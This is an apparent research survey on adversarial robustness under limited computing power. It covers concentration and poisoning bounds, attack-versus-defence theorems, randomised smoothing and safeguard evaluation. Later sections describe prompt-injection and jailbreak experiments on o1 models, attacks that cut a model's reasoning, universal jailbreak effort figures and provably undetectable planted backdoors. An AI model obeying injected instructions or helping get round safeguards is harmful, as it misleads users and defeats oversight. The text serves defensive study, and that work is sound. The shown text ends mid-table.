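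For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, $\sqrt n$ is 28, or 3.6% of the pixels. But with the constants included, the formula gives about 12,900 changes when $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, far more than there are pixels. If $\delta$ stays at 0.01, the formula gives fewer changes than pixels only when the classifier errs on more than 16% of unaltered images. The bound on the running time also contains a factor of $n^{12}$, which is about $5\times10^{34}$ for 784 pixels.

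### Smaller errors and fewer changes

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed most of the dependence on $\varepsilon$. The earlier attack works poorly when $p$ starts near zero, because it ignores any change smaller than a fixed amount, even one that doubles $p$. The new attacker instead changes a coordinate when doing so would multiply $p$ by at least $e^\lambda$, or when keeping the original value would divide $p$ by at least that factor.

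To count the changes, consider $\ln(1/p)$, which starts at $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and has to reach 0. Every change lowers it by at least $\lambda$ on average, while each unchanged coordinate raises it by at most $\lambda^2/2$ on average. Hence

$$\lambda\cdot\mathbb E[\text{changes}]\le\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\frac{n\lambda^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives an average of at most $\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ changes. The attacker gives up if $p$ becomes too small to estimate by sampling, but this rarely happens.

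The table compares the two bounds on the average number of changes when the attacker raises the error to 99%. A dash means the bound exceeds $n$.

| Error on unaltered inputs | 2018 bound, $n=784$ | 2019 bound, $n=784$ | 2018 bound, $n=10^6$ | 2019 bound, $n=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 60 | 46,000 | 2,100 |
| 1% | – | 85 | 460,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | – | 104 | – | 3,700 |

If the number of changes has a fixed limit instead of a limit on its average, the proof gives about $2\sqrt{n\ln(1/(\varepsilon\delta))}$ changes, or 170 pixels for $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$. For comparison, Harper's theorem shows that when the 784 bits are uniformly random, adversarial examples exist at an average distance of at most about 33 flips. The order of growth cannot be improved, but an attacker with unlimited time may need several times fewer changes.

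The attack tests many strings that differ from the input in far more places than the attacker may change. Etesami and colleagues prove that some such tests are necessary. An attacker who tests only strings within this limit gets the answer "no error" every time until it succeeds. It learns nothing from these answers, so it could choose all its tests in advance, and against a secret pattern like the one above it would then need more than polynomially many tests.

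### Which inputs and which changes the theorems cover

The coordinates may follow any distributions, including different ones, as long as they are independent. The 2019 theorem also allows some coordinates to cost more to change than others. For other ways of measuring a change, the results are weaker:

- For independent Gaussian coordinates under the $\ell_1$ norm, a distance of order $\sqrt{n\ln(1/(\varepsilon\delta))}$ is again enough. The proof replaces each Gaussian number with $n$ coin flips, whose number of heads is approximately Gaussian, and runs the attack on the flips.
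- For the same inputs under the $\ell_2$ norm, the fast attack needs a distance of about $n^{1/4}$ times a power of $\log n$. Adversarial examples exist at a distance that does not grow with $n$, so a bounded attacker could still be at a disadvantage here. A similar gap remains for points on a sphere.
- For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, neither paper gives an attack. Independent Gaussian coordinates are barely concentrated under this norm. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, show that the region that is hardest to reach depends on a single coordinate. If it has probability 1%, an attacker needs a budget of 4.65 standard deviations per coordinate to reach it from 99% of inputs.

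To recognise errors, the attacker also needs the true labels of the random strings it tests, except under the corrupted-input loss. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that under this loss, the same procedure can look for strings on which the classifier changes its answer. If a classifier gives each of two answers half the time, the 2019 bound implies that the attacker can switch its answer on 784 independent pixels with at most about 66 changes on average. This holds even if the classifier is the true labelling rule. When coordinates are independent, two common labels can never be far apart, so truth proximity fails at this budget.

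Independence is a more natural assumption for training examples than for pixels. In a poisoning attack, each training example acts as a coordinate. Suppose a learner misclassifies a particular test input for 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples. By the 2019 bound, an attacker can make this error almost certain by replacing about 680 examples on average with other, correctly labelled ones. The attack runs in polynomial time if training does, but the attacker has to train a new classifier for every random completion it tests.

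### Why signatures escape the attack

Two of the four researchers who attached signatures to inputs had also proved the 2018 theorem. The two results are compatible because a signature depends on the message it signs. A block of bits independent of the rest of the input would contain no information about the rest, so it could not certify it.

The signed input in the earlier example has 18,704 bits. If these bits were independent and the classifier erred on 1% of inputs, a fast attacker could fool it on 99% of inputs with about 830 flips. But with valid signatures, a bounded attacker gains almost nothing even with 1,024 flips.

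The attack fails when it draws the remaining coordinates at random. Once the message has changed, the attacker would have to forge a matching signature or switch to a new key, and switching takes more flips than its budget allows.

Etesami and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent coordinates, but under a different attack model. After each change, the later coordinates are redrawn to fit the new beginning, and these redrawn values do not count towards the attacker's budget. This suits protocols in which several parties toss a coin together by sending messages in turn, since later parties respond to earlier messages. It does not suit attacks on a finished photograph or a signed message, where the rest of the input stays fixed unless the attacker uses more of the budget to change it.

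### Are photographs concentrated?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the theorems that assume independent coordinates do not apply. If we drew each pixel of a handwritten digit independently, making it black as often as it is in real digits, we would get scattered speckles. Etesami and colleagues state that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

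Photographs could still be concentrated, since concentration does not require independence, but this is doubtful for small budgets. Suppose that no small change turns a picture of something else into a picture of a ship, and that a classifier labels everything correctly except ships, which it calls trucks. On CIFAR-10 it errs on 10% of the images, and an attacker cannot raise this figure, because no other image is close to a ship. Concentration therefore cannot force a robust risk above 10% on classifiers whose ordinary risk is 10% or less.

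Measurements agree with this. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for error regions that grow as little as possible under attack at the usual budget of 8/255. They covered dense clusters of CIFAR-10 images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. One region contained 5.94% of the test images and grew to 18.13% under attack. They also chose a region to match the ordinary error of a robustly trained network from 2018. Under attack, that region grew to about 29%, while the network failed on 53%. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces and raised the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%.

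The best network of 2024 falls about 20 percentage points short of that limit, so concentration explains little of its failure. However, *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) warns that it is unclear how closely a limit estimated from samples matches that of the underlying distribution. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) still describes the concentration of natural images as unknown, and argues that the labels matter too. A search for the best region ignores labels, so it may choose a region where no trained classifier would make its errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues also note that finding a classifier with such an error region may be infeasible. Their result is therefore compatible with a computational barrier for the learner.

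Limiting the attacker's computation would protect photographs the way it protects signed messages only if small changes to the pixels broke a relation between them that a classifier can check but the attacker cannot restore. Unlike a signature, the known relations between pixels seem easy to restore, since image generators can replace part of a picture with something that fits the rest.

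## What if attacker and defender have different computing budgets?

The outcome can depend on the ratio between the attacker's and defender's budgets. In classification, when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power, either one attack fools every defender with the smaller budget or one defence withstands every attacker with the smaller budget. When an input can have many right answers and the gap is slightly smaller, neither such an attack nor such a defence may exist.

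Polynomial-time analysis ignores the ratio between the attacker's and defender's budgets, because it counts both $n^2$ and $n^6$ steps as efficient. Gluch and colleagues therefore measure each party's budget by the number of gates in its Boolean circuit, which is roughly the number of steps it takes. They allow one party $S$ gates and its opponents at most $S^{1/\rho}$. At $\rho=1$ the budgets are equal, and at $\rho=2$ a party with $10^{12}$ gates faces opponents with at most $10^6$.

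### One attack for all defenders, or one defence for all attackers

In this setting there is no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any input. In return, the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. A wrong answer counts as an error even if the defender flags the input, but the defender detects the attack if it flags the attacker's inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones.

A transferable attack is a procedure that produces inputs without seeing any model. It works against defenders of a given size if all of them answer these inputs wrongly a substantial part of the time and flag them about as often as ordinary inputs. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because an attacker can usually find strange inputs that nobody can label and can always send an ordinary input that nobody would flag.

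An adversarial defence publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, and keeps only a random string secret. The classifier must be accurate on ordinary inputs. The defence must also hold against every attacker of a given size, even one who studies everything published. Either the classifier answers the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule flags them at a different rate than it flags ordinary inputs.

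If no transferable attack exists, each attacker fails against some defender, but perhaps a different one each time. This does not immediately give a defence that works against every attacker. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others.

In one simple task that has a defence, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to $2^n-1$, and the label is 1 from some unknown threshold upwards. The defence flags a new number if both labels would fit the training examples. The classifier can err only on flagged numbers. If the classifier's error and failure probability are each at most 1%, the defence flags at most 3% of ordinary inputs on average. If an attacker fools the classifier a quarter of the time, the defence flags at least a quarter of the attacker's inputs, however much computing power the attacker has.

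Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt, gives a task with a transferable attack. Each input contains the public key, a plain bit and an encrypted bit, and the true label is the value of the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits are equal, so a learner can get the label by reading the plain bit. The attacker encrypts a random bit and puts an independent random bit next to it. A defender who cannot decrypt is wrong about half the time and cannot tell these inputs from ordinary ones, because doing so would reveal something about the encrypted bit.

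Gluch and colleagues show that anyone can modify any classification task to allow a transferable attack. Every ordinary input gets an encrypted 0, which doesn't affect its label, while an encrypted 1 reverses the label. The attacker sends an ordinary input with an encrypted random bit. This construction gives no reason to expect transferable attacks in unmodified tasks.

### Attack, defence or watermark

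In 2024, Głuch and colleagues proved that every learning task has at least one of a transferable attack, an adversarial defence and a watermark. A watermark lets the person who trained a model recognise copies of it. The trainer publishes the model and keeps some test questions. Someone with enough computing power to train a model from scratch can answer them well, but someone with less gets many of them wrong, even with the published model, and cannot tell the questions from ordinary inputs.

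The 2024 paper also gives a rule of thumb that a defender with a budget of about $T^2$ can build a defence against an attacker with a budget of $T$, whenever such a defence exists under the paper's assumptions.

Grzegorz Głuch returned to the question with Shafi Goldwasser and Anastasiia Struss. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they prove that the watermark is unnecessary when the gap between the two computing budgets is quadratic. A watermark's test questions fool defenders who have the published model, so they also fool defenders of the same size who don't.

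The theorem applies to every classification task that a circuit of size $\sqrt S/(4\log S)$ can learn, provided that evaluating the learned classifier takes at most $S$ gates. At least one of the following then exists:

- a transferable attack of size $O(S)$ that works against all defenders of size up to $\sqrt S/\log S$;
- an adversarial defence of size $O(S)$ that works against all attackers of size up to $3\sqrt S/(4\log S)$.

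For $S=10^{12}$, $\sqrt S$ is a million and $\log_2 S$ is about 40. The attack therefore defeats defenders with up to about 25,000 gates, and the defence withstands attackers with up to about 19,000 gates. Describing this as a trillion gates against a million is correct only up to a logarithmic factor.

### Where the square comes from

The proof treats the contest as a game on a large table with a row for each small attacker and a column for each small defender. Each entry is the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly, plus a measure of how differently the defender flags that input. The attacker tries to minimize this sum and the defender tries to maximize it.

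John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers such games when both sides may choose their moves at random. It states that some random mixture of attackers holds every defender to at most a certain value, and some random mixture of defenders guarantees at least that value against every attacker. If the value is low, the mixture of attackers is a transferable attack. If it is high, the mixture of defenders leads to an adversarial defence. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each move a third of the time does equally well against every opponent.

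The best mixture might contain a huge number of circuits, but Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that a small sample from it is nearly as good. Suppose we draw $k$ circuits from the mixture and then choose among them with equal probability. For any one opponent, the probability that the sample's average result is far from the mixture's falls exponentially in $k$. There are about $2^{O(s\log s)}$ opponents of size $s$, so $k$ of order $s\log s$ is enough for all of them at once, just as the sample size for a finite class of classifiers depends on the logarithm of the class size. A circuit that contains $k$ circuits of size $s$ has size about $s^2$, up to logarithmic factors, which is why the stronger side needs a quadratic advantage.

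The mixture of defenders isn't yet a defence, because a defence has to publish one classifier. Gluch and colleagues publish an ordinary learned classifier and use the mixture in the flagging rule. The rule uses a private coin toss to choose between copying the mixture's flag and flagging the input if the mixture's label differs from the classifier's. If an attacker finds an input that the classifier mislabels, the mixture often either flags it or labels it correctly. Copying the flag catches the input in the first case, and comparing labels catches it in the second, because the correct label differs from the classifier's.

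### How strong are the guarantees?

The table compares the 2024 and 2026 results at two settings. The first two columns of numbers describe the attack, and the last two describe the defence. A defence needs to meet only one of its two conditions against each attacker.

| Result | Attack: defenders err at least | Attack: flag rates differ by less than | Defence: classifier errs less than | Defence: flag rates differ by at least |
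|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first setting | 21% | 58 points | 92% | 0.05 points |
| 2026, first setting | 21% | 2 points | 54% | 0.1 points |
| 2024, second setting | 10% | 80 points | 44% | 0.0005 points |
| 2026, second setting | 10% | 1 point | 25% | 0.005 points |

The 2024 attack guarantee is weak, because a defender who flags the attacker's inputs 58 percentage points more often than ordinary ones has noticed the attack. The 2026 result is much better, but its defence guarantees are modest. An error rate of 54% on a task with two labels is worse than tossing a coin. At the second setting, the 25% limit is more useful, but the defence may instead rely on a difference of 0.005 percentage points in the flag rates. If the rule flags about half of ordinary inputs, detecting that difference takes hundreds of millions of inputs.

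The hidden constant is also large. At the second setting with $S=10^{12}$, the proof's formulas give a mixture of roughly $10^{19}$ gates, because the number of sampled circuits grows with the inverse square of the required precision. A smaller mixture may exist, but the proof doesn't provide one.

The proof shows that a mixture exists but gives no practical way to find it, since the table has a row for every attacker with about 25,000 gates. The circuits may even contain built-in information that nobody knows how to compute. The result is therefore less encouraging than Gluch and colleagues suggest. They call it good news either way, because either there is a defence that we can use, or there is no point in trying harder at that budget. For the same reason, a defender can use the 2024 rule of thumb to work out how large a defence needs to be, but not how to build it. A defender who fails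 with a budget of $T^2$ may simply have used a bad method.

A quadratic gap is also very wide at the scale of modern machine learning. The network that holds the CIFAR-10 robustness record took more than $10^{21}$ operations to train. The square root of that is about $3\times10^{10}$, which a laptop can perform in about a second. An attacker with a fast graphics processor can perform $10^{15}$ operations in under a minute. The square of that is $10^{30}$, about the number of operations Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human-level robustness would require.

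### Tasks with many valid answers

The defence in the proof depends on each input having only one correct label, so that if two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. But two good translations of a sentence can differ, so a disagreement between translators doesn't show that either made a mistake. The defender also can't check the answers directly, because it sees only examples of valid ones.

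Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. It uses a long computation that has to run step by step. A question contains the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps and a short certificate that the state is right. A valid answer is any certified state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further on. In ordinary questions $\ell$ is usually small, because each value is half as likely as the one before. Half of questions are encrypted so that nobody without the key can see $\ell$.

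A trained model can answer ordinary questions by storing a few certified states from far along the computation, each of which answers every sufficiently earlier question. To attack such a model, the attacker asks a question and then uses each answer as the next question:

1. The attacker encrypts a question with a key that it can undo, asks the model, decrypts the answer and checks the certificate.
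2. If the answer is valid, it becomes the next question, at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further on. Since $\sqrt\ell$ grows by about $1/2$ each time, about two million answers in a row would reach step $10^{12}$.
3. A model whose training ran for fewer steps has to fail somewhere before that. The attacker encrypts the question on which it failed and sends it. (Half the time it sends an ordinary unencrypted question instead, to match the usual proportions.)

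Because the question is encrypted, the defender can't tell that it comes from much further along than usual, and so can't flag it. Gluch and colleagues prove that this attack makes any low-compute published model err with probability close to $1/4$ or more.

### Computing after the question arrives

A defender who may compute after seeing the question can easily answer it by continuing the computation from the certified state the question contains. For a question at step $10^{12}$, this takes a million steps. The attacker can't ask about a state much further on, because it would have to compute that state first. Gluch and colleagues call this approach an active adversarial defence. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, lets the defender do the same for encrypted questions without learning what they contain.

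With a training budget of order $S$, the active defence withstands attackers of size $O(S)$ and uses about $\sqrt S$ computation, times a polynomial in $n$, to answer each question. No published model with the same training budget withstands even attackers of size about $\sqrt S$ times the computation needed to run the model. The exact exponent is $1/(2\eta)$ instead of $1/2$, where $\eta<1$ measures how little parallel processing speeds up the computation. For example, if $\eta=0.9$ and $S=10^{12}$, then $S^{1/(2\eta)}$ is about 4.6 million, while $\sqrt S$ is a million.

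The published model loses because the theorem limits its computation to well below $\sqrt S$ per answer. If it could use a million steps on each question, the defender could publish the continuation procedure itself. The theorem therefore compares answers that take little computation with answers that take a lot, which makes it relevant to how much computation to use on each input.

The task also has no transferable attack, because of the active defence. This defence uses nothing from training, so it is a small defender that no attacker of size $O(S)$ can fool. Since no published model is safe either, the two-way theorem fails for this task.

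The result depends on several strong cryptographic assumptions:

- a form of fully homomorphic encryption in which keys belong to named identities, so that the attacker can decrypt answers to its own test questions;
- computations that remain slow even with many processors working in parallel;
- certificates for a computation that can be extended one step at a time.

A second version of the task measures budgets in examples instead of computing steps. Each question contains a proof that someone knows $\ell$ digital signatures, and an answer must contain a proof of knowing at least $\ell+\sqrt\ell$. The defender succeeds by collecting about $\sqrt K$ fresh examples after seeing the question, where $K$ is the number used in training. This version also assumes short zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone knows the signatures without revealing them.

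Gluch and colleagues leave open whether every learnable task with many valid answers has an attack or a defence when the gap between the attacker's and defender's computing budgets is quadratic or a larger polynomial. They also don't know whether the two-way theorem for classification still holds at smaller gaps.

### Reasoning models under attack

The theory was partly a response to experiments on language models that reason before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them that an attack was coming.

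In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or to add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the passage with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model wrote the attacks, using its earlier failures to improve them over up to 25 attempts. Longer attacks and more attempts worked better, but a fixed attack's success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker hid instructions in a web page that the model was reading.

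Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them the level. They collected 20 successful prompts per level and then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |
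| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. That is a real obstacle for an attacker, but a much smaller one than the near-zero success rates in the arithmetic tests. The differences among the middle levels are probably noise. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an average based on 20 successes would have a standard error of about a fifth of its value.

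### When more reasoning does not help

More reasoning gave little protection when the rules were ambiguous. In one test, the attacking model could freely reword requests for harmful information, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to their grader, which counted answers as harmful even when the model's rules allowed the reworded request. This explanation is plausible, since longer reasoning can't settle what the rules leave open, but it also means the test couldn't measure robustness well.

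Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A prompt that got the model to think less made attacks considerably more successful against o1-mini, with a smaller effect on o1-preview. The model also sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases. Asking for more reasoning helps on average, but unusually long reasoning on a particular input can be a sign that an attack has succeeded.

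The strongest attacker could insert arbitrary vectors into the model's internal representation of the text and improve them using the model's gradients. When the vectors could be any length, a small number of them succeeded almost every time. When their length was limited, more reasoning helped the model resist, but attacks with enough vectors still worked well at the levels tested. Ordinary users of a commercial model can't do this, but anyone who can download a model's weights can.

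The evidence for images is weaker. A version of o1 that accepts images classified altered pictures more accurately when it reasoned for longer, but the alterations were designed to fool Google's Bard. An attack aimed at o1 itself might have done better. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Francesco Croce and colleagues, who tested image defences that do extra computation after seeing the input. When the attacks took the defences into account, none of the defences improved on a fixed model, and all of them needed more computation.

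In later work, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves the robustness of models that process images and text, but only if they were robust enough to begin with. It hypothesizes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the training data. It therefore recommends first training on some attacked data, even a small amount, so that each unit of computation helps more later. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from extra reasoning depend on hiding that reasoning from the attacker, and that it can reduce robustness when the attacker sees it.

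These findings don't fit the theory closely. The active defence in the constructed task ignores the trained model, while extra reasoning seems to work best when training has already provided much of the robustness. Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that their defence resembles a separate certified computation more than a model that reasons for longer. They also show that their separation can't occur when every input has one correct answer, because the defender can then run the expensive computation inside the flagging rule. Yet the clearest experimental gains came from arithmetic, where each problem has one correct answer. The theorem proves that computing after seeing the input can help, but it probably doesn't explain why extra reasoning helped o1.

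The experiments also cover a narrow range of attacker budgets, with at most 25 attempts for the automated attacker. A closer test would increase both budgets over several orders of magnitude and measure how much more computation the attacker needs to keep a fixed success rate, say 50%, when the defender's reasoning doubles. If the attacker's computation also doubles, neither side gains an advantage from larger budgets. If it quadruples, the defender has the quadratic advantage, and a defence that takes a million steps per answer would force the attacker to use on the order of a trillion.

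## Can a safety guarantee for AI rest on the attacker's limited computing power?

A safety guarantee can rest on the attacker's limited computing power where cryptography provides the protection, as with signed inputs. Nobody has yet given such a guarantee for the behaviour of a trained model. Developers and government testers measure how much effort people need to break a model's safeguards, and some of their figures have risen sharply. But there may be easier attacks that nobody has found, so these figures are only an upper limit on the effort required.

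### Filling in the blanks

"This classifier resists attackers with limited computing power" is not yet a claim that anyone could test. Whoever makes it has to specify:

- the attacker's resources, such as computing steps, queries, money or working hours;
- the attacker's access, which may range from typing questions to reading every weight of the model;
- the changes the attacker may make to an input;
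- the distribution of the inputs the attacker starts from;
- the probability of failure that remains;
- the hardness assumption, meaning the problem that a successful attacker would have to solve.

The earlier example with signed inputs specifies all six, including the roughly $2^{128}$ steps an ordinary computer needs to forge a signature. A large quantum computer could forge one quickly, so the guarantee also has to specify the type of computer.

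A safety guarantee can be worthless if it leaves a condition unspecified, such as who chooses the inputs. A classifier that errs on one photograph in a million gives little protection if the attacker can choose which photograph to submit.

### Certificates that hold against every attacker

Certified robustness does not depend on the attacker's computing power or skill. A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated radius alters the classifier's answer.

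The usual method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) describes the standard version, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the answer that the underlying classifier gives most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy. If $p_A$ is above $1/2$, the answer stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

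$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard Gaussian number falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is 1.16.

An attacker who moves the input by a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, the classifier gives the winning answer exactly on one side of a plane perpendicular to the move, and the attacker moves the cloud towards the other side. The winning answer then has probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above $1/2$ as long as $r<R$.

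Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. Cohen and colleagues took up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. With that many copies, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or almost two minutes per image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence. This limits the radius to $3.8\sigma$, and doubling that limit would take about $5\times10^{14}$ copies.

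More noise also extends the radius, but it obscures the image. With colour values from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. Certifying that distance with $\sigma=0.5$ requires the classifier to give the same answer on more than 99.97% of noisy copies, even though the noise added to each colour value is typically half the full range.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists it for several methods from 2019 and 2020 that use other kinds of noise and measure changes to the image in the $\ell_1$ norm.

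| Data set and noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace noise | 60.4% | 38.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, Laplace noise | 42.8% | 39.5% | 22.8% | 10.4% |

The 2026 method improves on standard smoothing and is nearly ten times as fast, but these radii are still small. A radius of 3 allows an attacker to change three colour values over their whole range, or to spread the same total change over the image. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds up to about 96.

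*RRISE* saves computation by training a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities, and it calibrates those predictions once on data. Such a calibration normally holds on average for inputs that resemble the calibration data. Inputs supplied by an attacker may not resemble that data, so the certificate may no longer be fully independent of the attacker.

Exact verification analyses the network instead of sampling its answers. Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. Once the verifier knows which units receive positive numbers, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find the attacker's best change. Each unit whose input can change sign within the radius may double the number of cases, so 20 such units can give about a million linear programs, and 300 can give about $2\times10^{90}$. Good verifiers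 skip most cases, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, every fast verifier fails on some networks. A verifier that finishes produces either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists, whereas smoothing may fail to certify an input that has no adversarial example.

A robustness certificate stays valid as computers get faster, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. However, it covers only changes within a certified radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* points out that larger changes can still fool a classifier while the picture looks the same to a person. For language models, it is hard even to say what the radius should be, because people can ask for the same forbidden information in so many different ways that no small neighbourhood of one sentence contains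 them all.

### What cryptographers have that model developers lack

Cryptographers can usually back a claim of security with a reduction from a problem that many people have failed to solve for decades. In robust classification, such reductions exist only for tasks where someone built cryptography into the data, such as the tasks with signatures. No one has shown that fooling an ordinary image classifier or language model would solve any problem of independent interest.

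Cryptographic schemes also have a security parameter, such as the length of a key. Each extra bit adds almost no work for the defender but doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key. For models, the nearest equivalents are more reasoning, more noisy copies and more layers of monitoring. None of these has been proven to increase the attacker's work exponentially. In the tests by Zaremba and colleagues, people needed only about twice as many attempts when the model did more reasoning.

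People publicly try to break models' defences through leaderboards, paid competitions and rewards for reporting weaknesses. But cryptographers have attacked the same few ciphers for decades, while developers replace a model or its safeguards within months, so each new version starts without a record of withstanding attacks.

Limited computing power also restricts what a defender can check. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter outside the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, also under cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant weaknesses in it that no efficient inspection will detect. A guarantee may therefore have to specify who trained the model, because an efficient test can't replace trust in the trainer.

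The table compares what a defender can currently specify in three cases.

| | Randomised smoothing | Signed inputs | Safeguards on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's resources | Unlimited | Far fewer than $2^{128}$ steps on an ordinary computer | The hours, queries or money that testers spent |
| Attacker's access | Everything | Everything except the signing keys | Usually text in and text out |
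| Allowed changes | Any within the certified radius | 1,024 flips | Any text |
| Inputs covered | The certified input | Random inputs from the task | A fixed list of harmful requests |
| Remaining failures | A chosen probability of sampling error, such as 0.1% | 1%, plus the chance of forgery | An estimate from the weaknesses testers found |
| Assumption | None | Nobody can forge a signature | Real attackers do no better than the testers |

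### Attackers described by skill, money and time

Government testers and laboratories increasingly describe attackers in everyday terms. In its February 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, and recommends that they name the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make. It also advises them to gather evidence, partly through outside testers, and to reassess the safeguards regularly because new attacks may appear after release.

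Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work this out for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
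2. A red team, a group of people paid to attack the system as a test, tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered after a given number of hours.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to return after an account ban, and the developer adds that time for every ban the red team would have received.
4. The developer combines the results with estimates of how long novices would be willing to work and how likely they are to succeed. The result is the expected harm that the assistant adds.

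Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 200 hours without an AI assistant and 120 hours with an unprotected one. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours, the assistant saves no time. If it takes 10 hours, the assistant still saves 70.

The argument relies on a promise to respond to rising risk rather than on a hardness assumption. The developer keeps attacking its own system after release, and buys attack methods on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. It also promises to reduce the risk within a month of seeing it rise towards the agreed threshold, though Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary placeholder. The developer must therefore also estimate how much harm could occur in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

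This design is sensible because the argument can survive a broken safeguard. Its weak point is that the month starts only when the developer notices the break, so an attacker who keeps a method secret may have much longer. The argument also assumes that red team members are on average more competent than individual novices and have good reasons to try hard. A developer can partly check this, but a novice who obtains an expert's method is no longer limited to a novice's abilities.

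### How much effort have attacks taken?

Most of these measurements concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for most or all harmful requests in some field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one. The institute calls this a 40-fold increase, although the expert used an already public weakness on the earlier system and had to develop a new method for the later one.

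A factor of 40 is a large practical gain, but it is equivalent to adding only five or six bits to a cryptographic key. The gain was also uneven, since basic, widely available methods still broke some recent systems and safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found little relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks ($R^2=0.097$), so developers can't rely on more capable models to be safer without further work.

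In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.5 against malicious cyber requests. The Decoder reported that developing a universal jailbreak took six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that monitor conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, though it refused too many harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested later versions on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

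| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
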